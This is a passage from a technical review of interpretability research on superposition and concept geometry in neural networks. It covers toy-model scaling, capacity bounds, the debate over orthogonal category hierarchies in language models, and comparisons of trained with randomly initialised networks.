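The first experiments used a toy model based on the one by Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of N feature strengths, most of them zero. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 2. By default, one feature is present on average. The network compresses the list into d numbers by adding up the vectors of the features that are present. It then reads each feature with the naive readout, adds a learned constant and applies a ReLU. Training minimises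 the squared difference between this output and the original list. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With ordinary decay, rare features improve the network's performance too little to offset this shrinkage, so the network drops most of them. At a setting of 0.1, it kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which left little need for overlap. They also used negative settings, which push the length of every feature's vector towards 1. At −1, the network kept all 10,240 features, so they had to overlap.

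The first premise of the argument from geometry is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In this control, the toy model had the same data and width in both cases, and an optimiser setting determined whether the premise was true. Geometry had an effect only after training had made the network keep the extra features.

The loss also scaled differently in the two settings. With little superposition, most of the loss came from features the network had dropped, so it depended on how common those features were and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for three very different frequency distributions. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where 1 means an exact 1/d law. Geometry explains this pattern, because interference is proportional to overlap, the loss depends on the square of the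 interference, and squared overlaps average about 1/d.

The law did not hold when some features were much more common than others. The network then kept the common features nearly orthogonal and crowded the rare ones together. Among the features with the longest vectors, the mean squared overlap was close to the Welch minimum. Among the rest it was higher, and in some cases it was near 1 and barely fell as width increased. The crowding came from an objective that gives little weight to errors on rare features. The number of dimensions didn't require it, and co-occurrence can't explain it, because the features in this experiment occurred independently of one another.

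Liu and colleagues then examined the output matrices of real language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. An output matrix has one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the model scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation. The vectors are in superposition because there are more than 50,000 of them in at most several thousand dimensions, and none had shrunk to zero.

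Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d across the four families. The researchers call these data "quite noisy" and didn't fit a line to them. They did fit the models' losses on four collections of text, which fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. That fit had 18 adjustable numbers, including a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection.

### Why the law can't tell chance from optimisation

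Random vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. The lowest possible value for N vectors is (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), which approaches 1/d as N grows. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the two values are 0.000244 and 0.000224, a difference of 8%. For a million vectors, the difference is 0.4%. Such differences are too small to detect in noisy data from models that also differ in their design and training, so a 1/d trend across models doesn't show that training arranges the token vectors as well as geometry allows.

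*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, uses this similarity to replace the trained vectors in its theory with vectors whose overlaps behave like those of random projections. The theory still predicts the toy model's loss well.

The spread of the overlaps would be more informative than their average, because all pairs overlap by the same amount in a perfectly even arrangement but vary in a random one. Liu and colleagues found that when features in their toy model had similar frequencies, overlap sizes varied much less than they would by chance, so training had improved on a random arrangement. They didn't report the same comparison for the language models.

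An average can also hide the overlaps that matter for entanglement. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs. If one pair in ten thousand had a cosine of 0.5, there would be 125,000 strongly overlapping pairs, but they would raise the mean squared overlap in 4,096 dimensions by only about 10%. The 1/d law could therefore hold while thousands of related words overlapped because of their meaning. Liu and colleagues expect some overlap of this kind, because "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which should make their vectors more similar.

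The law also concerns token vectors in the model's last step. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Concepts such as kindness and honesty aren't tokens, and researchers usually look for their directions in the middle layers, where nobody has a complete list of the features.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether closeness to the Welch minimum is a sign of learning. For a given set of feature directions, they calculated the least interference, averaged over pairs of features, that any linear readout could achieve, and divided it by the Welch minimum. Seven sets of random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a set of vectors can be almost ideal by this measure without any learning. They also examined 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices inside a language model, all from published models. All 40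 scored higher than random directions of the same number and dimension, at 1.0055 to 1.2018.

The excess came from an uneven division of the space. Each feature has a share between 0 and 1, called its leverage, and the shares add up to d. A feature with share h has a total squared interference of at least 1/h − 1, even with the best linear readout. If every feature has a share of 0.5, that minimum is 1. If half of them have 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the minimum averages 4.6, because it rises much more for the features with the smaller share than it falls for the others.

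Fitting an autoencoder might make the shares uneven regardless of what the model had learned. To check, Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders fitted to a small language model with autoencoders fitted to a copy with random weights. The autoencoders for the random copy scored only 1.0038 to 1.0065, closer to the minimum than those for the trained model in all ten layers. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that learning increases overlap beyond what chance would give.

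The training objective can matter far more than this. In a separate experiment with small networks, training on squared error gave scores of 19 to 32, while penalising the fourth power of the error gave about 1.0002. Both cases had the same number of features and dimensions, so dimensionality can't account for the difference.

### How many concepts a layer can hold and read

Storing many concepts is useful only if later layers can read them, and when many concepts are present at once, the errors from their overlaps can add up.

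Shi and colleagues show that if all N concepts vary independently on every input, even the best linear readout from d dimensions leaves at least N − d concepts' worth of variation unexplained. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, that is 99.6% of the total. The capacity results therefore assume sparsity, meaning that only a small number k of concepts are present in each input.

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs so that a fixed linear readout recovers every concept, whichever k of the N concepts are present. Each concept's strength lies between −1 and 1, and each readout must be correct to within ε. One way to meet this requirement is to give the concepts directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, because the other concepts present then add at most ε of error to any readout. Random directions satisfy this condition when the number of dimensions is proportional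 to k² ln N / ε².

They also proved that no other choice of directions and readouts can do much better. Any solution needs at least about (k²/log k) · log(N/k) dimensions, up to a factor that depends on ε. A nonlinear method from compressed sensing needs only about k log(N/k). Among the combinations of concept strengths that would produce the observed activation, it picks the one with the smallest total strength. Linear reading therefore needs many more dimensions when many concepts are present together, although in both cases the number of storable concepts grows exponentially with the width.

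How well a network can read overlapping concepts depends heavily on the readout. In a simple example, two independent concepts lie at opposite ends of a single axis, and each is present with probability p. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains half of the variation in each concept, however rare they are. A ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both are present, so it explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variation, which is 99% at p = 1%. A network could then read both concepts almost perfectly, even though their directions have the largest overlap possible, with a cosine of −1.

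The k² requirement is also a worst case, because it covers even combinations of concepts whose errors all have the same sign. Vompa studied the more typical case, in which errors from random directions have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows like √k instead of k. A number of dimensions proportional to k log N is then enough, with high probability, for any fixed set of k concepts.

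In 4,096 dimensions with a million concepts, the largest overlap between random directions is about 0.12, so four concepts together can add at most about 0.46 to any readout. This guarantees an error below 0.5 for every set of four concepts, but not for every set of five. Without noise, however, Vompa's formula allows 26 concepts at once with a 99% chance that all million readouts stay within 0.5 of their correct values. The formula assumes that the directions are random and independent of which concepts appear together. If training gave related concepts similar directions, the errors from concepts that appear together would no longer cancel in this way.

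These theorems establish what a designer could achieve. Guo and colleagues studied what training does in practice, using a toy model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were present on average. In narrow layers, the network gave some features vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally important. As the layer got wider, the network represented more features, and eventually all 10,000. The width needed to represent them all grew roughly in proportion to k log(N/k), where N is the total number of features and k is the average number present. The network always represented more features than the layer had dimensions, but when the layer was narrow, it left some features out as well as packing the others more tightly.

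Computing with concepts may require a wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any given list of "A and B" combinations of their inputs. If the number of layers and the numerical precision are fixed, the length of the list can grow only about as fast as the square of the network's width, while the number of stored concepts can grow exponentially with width. The result applies to networks that must handle every such list, so a network for one particular task may need less width.

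In all these capacity results, as with the dual basis, accurate reading depends on the overlap between one concept's direction and another concept's readout, so the directions themselves don't have to be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can keep this overlap small even if all the concept directions are nearly parallel. A simple version of their construction starts with nearly orthogonal directions of length 1 and adds the same vector to each, with length 3 and perpendicular to all of them. Any two of the new directions have a cosine of about 0.9, but the original directions still work as readouts because they are perpendicular to the added vector. This is possible only when vectors can be longer than 1. If the directions and readouts all have a length close to 1, accurate reading does require the directions of different concepts to be nearly orthogonal.

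## Comparing real concepts with random ones

Random directions in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal, so a finding about the angles between concepts means little without the same measurement on random concepts. For example, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported a pattern of right angles among nested categories such as animal, mammal and dog, but critics then produced the same pattern from nonsense categories.

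### Right angles between categories

Park and colleagues study the token vectors that a language model uses in its last step to score each possible next token. They define a causal inner product as one that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes.

They estimate it by whitening, which transforms a set of vectors so that they spread equally in all directions. A token's vector γ becomes

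g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average token vector and Cov(γ) is the matrix of variances and covariances. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first two have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls to 0.

Whitening the token vectors doesn't change the model's predictions, because the final activation undergoes a compensating transformation. It does change the angles between the vectors, and therefore their average overlap. Whitening spreads the vectors equally in all directions, which brings their mean squared cosine to about 1/d however much they originally overlapped, so low average overlap after whitening is not evidence about the model.

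In Park and colleagues' theory, adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word must have a dot product of 0. They use this to give each concept's vector a length as well as a direction. It follows that a parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between its child's vector and its own. For example, the "animal" vector is orthogonal to the "mammal" vector minus the "animal" vector.

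The theory predicts right angles for differences between concepts, but strong overlap between the concepts themselves. If animal is (1, 0, 0), mammal could be (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1). Mammal minus animal is then (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to animal. But animal and mammal are not orthogonal, since their cosine is 0.71. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the animal vector.

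Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. To find each category's vector, they looked for a direction along which its words lie close to one another but far from the rest of the vocabulary. Across the hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. Without whitening, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

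They also calculated that steering by adding the direction from plant to animal would raise the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of a reptile over a mammal would change by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across pairs of words was 1.2, so the odds for an individual pair could easily change by a factor of three. This is a weak test of spillover because the calculation used the same words used to determine the directions.

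Their other main result is about categories with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. The members' vectors are the corners of a polytope, the general term for shapes such as triangles and pyramids in any number of dimensions. Mammal, bird and fish, for instance, form a triangle.

### The same pictures from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the analysis on concepts that should not have this structure. They used a list of emotions, where joy and sadness should be opposites, and five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated things each. They also kept the animal categories but replaced the model's token vectors with random ones. They got much the same plots each time, and attribute this to whitening in a high-dimensional space, which makes almost all vectors nearly orthogonal.

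Their explanation begins with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and define a "lant" as a kind of blegg whose only member is a. These categories are invented and have nothing to do with a language model. If the tokens are the six axes and each category's vector is the average of its members, blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Lant minus blegg is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly.

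(Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum instead of an average, which would make the dot product −2. Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a vector turns the sum into an average, so the conclusion is correct.)

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. It can still make most of them nearly orthogonal, and invented hierarchies then approximately satisfy the theorem.

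Random vectors form polytopes even more easily. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a pyramid unless they lie in one plane. A set of points forms a polytope with a corner at each point unless one of them lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them. When there are fewer points than dimensions, the hull is flat and has no volume, so a random point has no chance of landing in it. In 2,048 dimensions, a category would need roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ members before a random vector was likely to fall inside their hull.

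Park replied online that the theory predicts more than a polytope, because the words of each category should also cluster at its corner. But nonsense categories produce such clusters too if the plot uses the same words that determined the corners. Park and colleagues' plots of the polytopes did this, because they used all the words to find the corners. The clusters appear because each word is part of its category's average. In the six-token example, every blegg has a dot product of 1/3 with the blegg vector and every rube has 0. For the average of 100 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, scaled so that the average itself scores 1, the 100 members score around 1 and other vectors around 0, with a spread of about √(100/2048), or 0.22.

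### What the baselines in the final paper show

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and later versions of the paper include several. In the most informative one, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the held-out 30% onto it. The held-out words scored close to 1, as the theory predicts, while random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, so that the vector for "dog" might now belong to "sandwich", the held-out words also scored close to 0. The words in a real category therefore have something in common that the words in a shuffled category lack.

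The baselines for the right angles are harder to interpret. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. They took this as evidence that the right angles aren't just a by-product of high-dimensional geometry. But geometry doesn't predict 0 here. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of ρ, the cosine between one of them and the difference (the other minus that one) is

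−√[(1 − ρ)/2],

a formula that appears in Gangloff (2026), *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. For two unrelated, orthogonal vectors it gives −0.71. So the random-parent baseline behaves as high-dimensional geometry says it should. It also exposes a gap in the critics' short explanation, since near-orthogonality by itself would put a child and its parent at −0.71 as well.

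Set inclusion brings the cosine to 0 in the nonsense cases. A lant is one of the bleggs, so its vector is part of the blegg average. Park and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an appendix, where they derive the right angle for random vectors whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Their shuffled baseline confirmed it, because the right angles remained after shuffling.

To weaken this effect, Park and colleagues sampled 70% of each category's words separately, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The real categories stayed close to 0, but the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning. However, sampling would cause a shift of about this size. For averages of random vectors, the expected value is −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent and −0.16 if it has a quarter as many. Separate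 sampling also leaves much of the inclusion in place, since about 70% of the words in a child's sample are still in its parent's.

Real categories could pass this test without any special arrangement of the hierarchy. Suppose half of all animal words are mammals, with average vector m, and half are birds, with average vector b. The animal average is then p = (m + b)/2, and

p · (m − p) = (‖m‖² − ‖b‖²)/4.

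This is 0 whenever m and b have the same length, whatever the angle between them. With more than two children, or children of different sizes, the dot products still average 0 if each child is weighted by its number of words. Park and colleagues' vectors aren't exactly averages, but the paper describes them as similar to averages. If a category's words have enough in common for a sample to estimate their average well, the angle should be close to a right angle. The split test therefore adds little to what the held-out words already showed.

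### Mathematical concepts

Gangloff's study removes set inclusion altogether. It covers 201 mathematical concepts that are related by definition. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff computed concept vectors from other models' activations on those texts. Each concept has its own texts, so a child concept's texts are never part of its parent's average.

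Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' method, including whitening, to 120 pairs of a concept and its parent, a broader concept that includes it, in two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The predicted cosine between parent and child-minus-parent was 0. The measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for a true parent and −0.70 for an unrelated concept. By the formula above, a concept had a cosine of only about 0.08 to 0.10 with its parent, against 0.02 with an unrelated concept. Parent and child were nearly orthogonal, as random vectors would be, so the parent could not also be orthogonal to the difference between them.

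This suggests that the right angles depend on how researchers select the examples. It doesn't overturn the measurements on Gemma, because Park and colleagues' theory concerns the vectors of single tokens at the model's last step, while Gangloff worked with whole texts and earlier layers.

The overlap between parent and child reappeared when Gangloff left out the whitening and used each concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts. With these vectors, a child's texts scored 72% to 85% as high on the parent's vector as the parent's own texts, while texts about unrelated structures scored around 0. The results depended just as much on which average Gangloff subtracted. For the same concepts in the same 7-billion-parameter model, the mean cosine between concept vectors was 0.80 after subtracting the average for non-mathematical texts, 0.73 after subtracting the average for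 generic mathematical texts, and 0.00 after subtracting the average over all the concepts. The first two methods leave in a component that all mathematical texts share, which makes even unrelated concepts look entangled.

Even without whitening, the vectors reflected distance in the hierarchy but not which concept includes which. A concept overlapped more with its parent than with a remote one. But when Gangloff compared a concept's ancestors with other concepts at the same distance, the ancestor scored higher in only 49% to 55% of comparisons, no better than chance. Simple word counts from the same texts gave the same result.

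A hierarchy can be missing from the angles between concept vectors and still be readable from the activations. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones and tested it on structures left out of its training data. The hard cases were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group S₃ is an abelian group, when it is a group but not abelian. The probe ranked true statements above near misses about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger.

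### Predicting a concept's parent

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies without relying on right angles. They fitted linear maps from a model's activation for a child, such as Tokyo, at one layer to its activation for the parent, Japan, at a later layer. Running a map backwards gives each parent a vector in the child's layer. To predict a new child's parent, they chose the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

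The researchers tested four models on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, keeping only relations that the model could already answer questions about. The predictions were right 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers among parents at the same level of the same hierarchy, accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%. The maps had therefore captured which child belongs to which parent, not just the difference between a city and a country.

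The shuffle came after fitting, so it doesn't show whether the method could also have fitted an invented hierarchy like the bleggs and rubes. The way Sakata and colleagues divided the data guards against this better. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Maps fitted to arbitrary labels would have nothing to carry over from one continent to another.

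The vectors could also change a model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the vector for a child's real parent and adding the vector for another made the model prefer the new parent in 56% of cases, while random directions of the same length succeeded in 0.14%. Random directions barely overlap with any direction that affects the answer, so vectors for the wrong parents would have been a more demanding control. Steering with the parent vectors worked much less well in some models. In Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but steering succeeded in only 12% of cases.

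These results are compatible with Gangloff's, because identifying a parent requires only that it overlap with the child more than the other candidates do. Using unwhitened vectors, Gangloff found that the direct parent overlapped with the child more than an unrelated structure did about 90% of the time. A model can represent a hierarchy without meeting the much stronger condition that the parent vector be exactly perpendicular to the child vector minus the parent vector.

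### Orthogonality as the default

Park and colleagues also compared the vectors for every pair of noun categories in Gemma, using shuffled token vectors as a baseline. Before shuffling, sibling categories such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines, and categories closer together in WordNet overlapped more. After shuffling, siblings were nearly orthogonal. Categories still overlapped only when one contained the other, because they still had words in common.

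The shuffle changes only which vector belongs to which word, so an overlap that it removes can't be due to the number of tokens or dimensions. In this case, high-dimensional geometry produces orthogonality by default, and the entanglement of related concepts departs from that default.

The critics' own emotion categories provide another example. Park pointed out that their plot had not included an estimated vector for joy, and calculated one from their word lists. Joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. They therefore overlap, rather than being orthogonal, as the plot had suggested, or opposite, as their meanings might suggest. The overlap may arise because both are emotions, just as mammal and bird overlap because both are animals.

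Park and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder dictionary with separate entries for animal, mammal and bird would contain strongly overlapping directions that are hard to tell apart. Entries for animal, "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would carry the same information with much less overlap. On this view, mammal and bird are entangled mostly because they share the animal component.

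Shuffling shows that this shared component depends on what the words mean, but it doesn't show how the model acquired it. One possible source is the text the model was trained on. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a similar hierarchy from how often words appear near one another, without assuming exact right angles.

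## Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show whether an overlap came from learning. The untrained network has the same design and receives the same inputs, but its weights are random. An overlap that appears in both networks doesn't require learning. If it appears only in the trained one, learning is responsible, though the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the training data or the training method.

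### What survives random weights

Activations in an untrained network retain structure from the inputs, so they are not random vectors. If a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix of independent random weights, the dot product of two outputs is close to a fixed multiple of the dot product of the two inputs. Random maps work in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma because of this property. Two inputs with a cosine of 0.8 produce outputs with a cosine of about 0.8, while two random vectors would be nearly orthogonal.

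Concept directions carry over in the same way, so an untrained network can show overlap that was already in its inputs. For example, an image might have two pixels, one in the centre and one at the edge. A small shape covers only the centre pixel, and a large shape covers both. Each covered pixel has the value 1 if the shape is dim and 2 if it is bright. The four images are then (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2). Subtracting the average small image from the average large one gives a size direction of (0, 1.5). Subtracting the average dim image from the average bright one gives a brightness direction of (1, 0.5), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.45. Size and brightness are uncorrelated in these images, since every combination appears once. Their directions overlap because both attributes change the edge pixel, and a random layer would roughly preserve that overlap.

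A network's architecture can add more overlap. If a wide layer with random weights ends in a ReLU, two inputs at right angles come out with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32, because no output can be negative. A second such layer raises the cosine to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. When all the inputs are at right angles to one another, this added overlap comes from a component that every activation shares, so subtracting the average activation removes it.

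In an untrained language model, each token starts with a random vector, so "dog" has no more in common with "puppy" than with "sandwich". But "dog" gets the same vector every time it occurs, so texts that share words have similar activations. French texts share words such as "le" and "est", so subtracting the average activation for other texts from the average for French texts would give a direction for French even in an untrained model.

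Researchers could easily credit learning with structure that random weights also produce. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, studied tiny networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. Bleher looked for groups of neurons whose joint suppression changes the activation of another neuron, and assembled these dependencies into a structure made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Networks that Bleher built by hand had at most 23 of these pieces, while trained networks had up to 365. Networks with random weights had structures similar in size to those of the trained networks. In one of the two designs, five of the twelve untrained structures were larger than the trained one for the same quadrant.

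### Training reduces overlap in vision models

The clearest measurement of overlap that includes this control comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They studied three families of encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. The test images came from collections that systematically vary several attributes. One of these, dSprites, varies shape, orientation, horizontal and vertical position, size and colour.

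For each attribute value, such as "square", the researchers averaged the vectors of all images with that value and subtracted the average over all images. The difference between the resulting vectors for two values of an attribute gives a direction for changing that attribute, for example from square to heart. The image collections contain every combination of attribute values, so correlations between attributes don't distort these directions.

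Directions for different attributes had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders and 0.32 in a CLIP-type encoder with random weights. The untrained encoder had the same kind of design and processed the same images, so training reduced the overlap by about two thirds.

Both figures are higher than random vectors would give. This type of encoder, ViT-L/14, outputs 768 numbers, and random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036. The untrained encoder's overlap of 0.32 is about nine times that, and the trained encoders' overlaps of 0.09 to 0.12 are about three times that. By the formula for effective dimension, the untrained encoder's overlap is typical of vectors spread over about 10 dimensions, and the trained encoders' overlaps are typical of vectors spread over roughly 70 to 120.

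So dimensionality doesn't explain most of the untrained encoder's overlap. The shared component that a ReLU produces doesn't explain it either, although both figures are 0.32, because taking differences between averages cancels anything that all activations share. Some of the overlap may come from the images, as in the example of size and brightness, and some from the encoder's design. Measuring the same cosines between raw pixels would help to separate these two sources.

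Uselis and colleagues also measured how well each image's vector could be written as a sum of one vector per attribute. Such sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the pretrained encoders and 12% to 42% in the random baseline, after a correction that stops a few dominant directions from inflating the score. The researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the possible attribute combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Probes were more accurate on encoders with higher scores, and the random encoder had both a low score and low accuracy. The correlation doesn't prove that a more additive structure causes better generalisation, since a generally better encoder might have both.

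### Does generalisation require right angles?

Uselis and colleagues offer a reason why training would make the directions for different attributes more orthogonal. A good encoder should let a classifier recognise familiar attributes in new combinations, such as a person sitting on a cat. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is possible only if those directions are orthogonal.

The theorem concerns k attributes with two values each, which makes 2ᵏ combinations. The encoder stays fixed, and gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each attribute with the standard classification loss. In one version of the theorem, the training examples can cover any set of just over half the combinations. In the other, they cover one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. With six attributes, that means 33 of the 64 combinations in the first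 version and 7 in the second.

The theorem has three conditions. First, for each of the 2ᵏ combinations, the space must contain a point that the classifiers label with that combination. Second, classifiers trained on any permitted set of examples must label all the combinations correctly. Third, classifiers trained on different permitted sets must give exactly the same probability for each attribute value on every input, which Uselis and colleagues call stability.

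If all this holds, each activation is a sum of one vector per attribute, and the directions for changing different attributes are orthogonal. The proof uses the known result that gradient descent on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Stability means that changing an object's colour can't affect the shape classifier, so that classifier's weights are orthogonal to the colour direction. The widest-gap property makes the same weights parallel to the shape direction, so the shape and colour directions are orthogonal. Conversely, activations with this structure meet the demands.

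Stability explains much of this result, as an example with two attributes shows. Suppose an object that is neither red nor square has its activation at the origin. Making it red adds u and making it square adds v, where both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.3. The "red" classifier is trained on objects that are neither, red only, and both. The widest gap between the red and non-red examples lies between the origin and u, so the classifier labels an activation red if its dot product with u exceeds 1/2. The missing combination, square only, has a dot product of 0.3 with u, so the classifier correctly labels it not red.

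If the training examples are objects that are neither red nor square, red only, and square only, the boundary runs parallel to v. Being square then has no effect on the classifier's score, and the classifier again labels all four combinations correctly. But the two classifiers differ in their confidence about the square-only object. On a scale where the nearest training examples score +1 and −1, it scores −0.4 with the first classifier and −1 with the second. The two scores are equal only if the cosine is 0.

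In this example, then, a cosine of 0.3 doesn't prevent generalisation, because every permitted training set still gives correct labels for every combination. Errors begin only when the cosine exceeds 0.5. At 0.6, the first classifier would label the square-only object red. Exact stability requires exact orthogonality, but Uselis and colleagues describe exact stability as an idealisation. They also show that without it, perfect linear classification is possible even when activations aren't sums of one vector per attribute. Real encoders have cosines around 0.1, well below the example's threshold of 0.5.

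The theorem requires orthogonality between attributes, such as colour and shape, but not between values of the same attribute, such as red and blue. It also can't apply to every concept in a network with superposition. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can recognise all combinations of k attributes only if the space has at least k dimensions. A network with superposition can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because most combinations of sparse concepts never occur. A network could therefore keep a few freely combining attributes close to orthogonal while packing thousands of rare concepts more tightly.

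The theorem also doesn't explain how training produces the geometry. It assumes that the encoder already exists and only the classifiers are retrained, whereas real training builds the encoder once, from one dataset. Separate experiments provide more direct evidence. When networks were trained from scratch on artificial data with ordinary classification losses, orthogonality emerged, especially when there were many attributes.

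### Autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in language models. They often judge the result by whether people or other models can describe what each dictionary entry responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores based on these descriptions depend on the language model having learned anything.

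The study used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of transformers (the standard design for language models). Autoencoders were fitted to the trained models and to three kinds of random ones. The first kind was the model as it stood before its first training step. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights in each matrix. The third was like the second but kept the trained token vectors, so it retained some learning. As a further control, the trained model was given a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so two occurrences of "dog" had different vectors.

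To score a dictionary entry, a language model wrote an explanation of the texts that activated it most. The same model then used the explanation to predict whether tokens marked in a set of texts had actually activated the entry. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish random single-layer transformers from trained ones.

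The first premise of the argument from geometry is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A large dictionary of describable directions is weaker evidence for this premise if a random transformer yields one too, because the dictionary then doesn't show that the network learned to pack concepts together.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and random weights preserve it. If an input is Dz, with concept directions D and mostly zero strengths z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The strengths are unchanged, so an autoencoder can still find the new directions WD. This is plausible because the smallest Pythia model represents about 50,000 tokens in 512 dimensions, so even before training it has about a hundred times as many token vectors as dimensions.

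The other explanation is that the random network creates or strengthens the sparse structure itself. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data, some in superposition and some Gaussian noise, through a small random network with two layers. Before the data entered the network, autoencoders described the superposed data much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, which suggests that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever their input. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues don't decide which explanation accounts for more of the result in transformers.

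Neither explanation involves learning. The first attributes the structure to the inputs and to having more tokens than dimensions, and the second attributes it to the architecture.

Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They point out that a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure in text already corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) need not be rare. Structure that a random network passes along from its input is therefore more likely to look meaningful in language than in chess.

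### Random features are mostly single tokens

A high score means that someone can describe an entry, and entries that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe. To check for such entries, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

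In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later layers had more entries that responded to a variety of tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise this way. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since an entry could respond to many tokens that have no meaning in common. But it distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the description scores don't.

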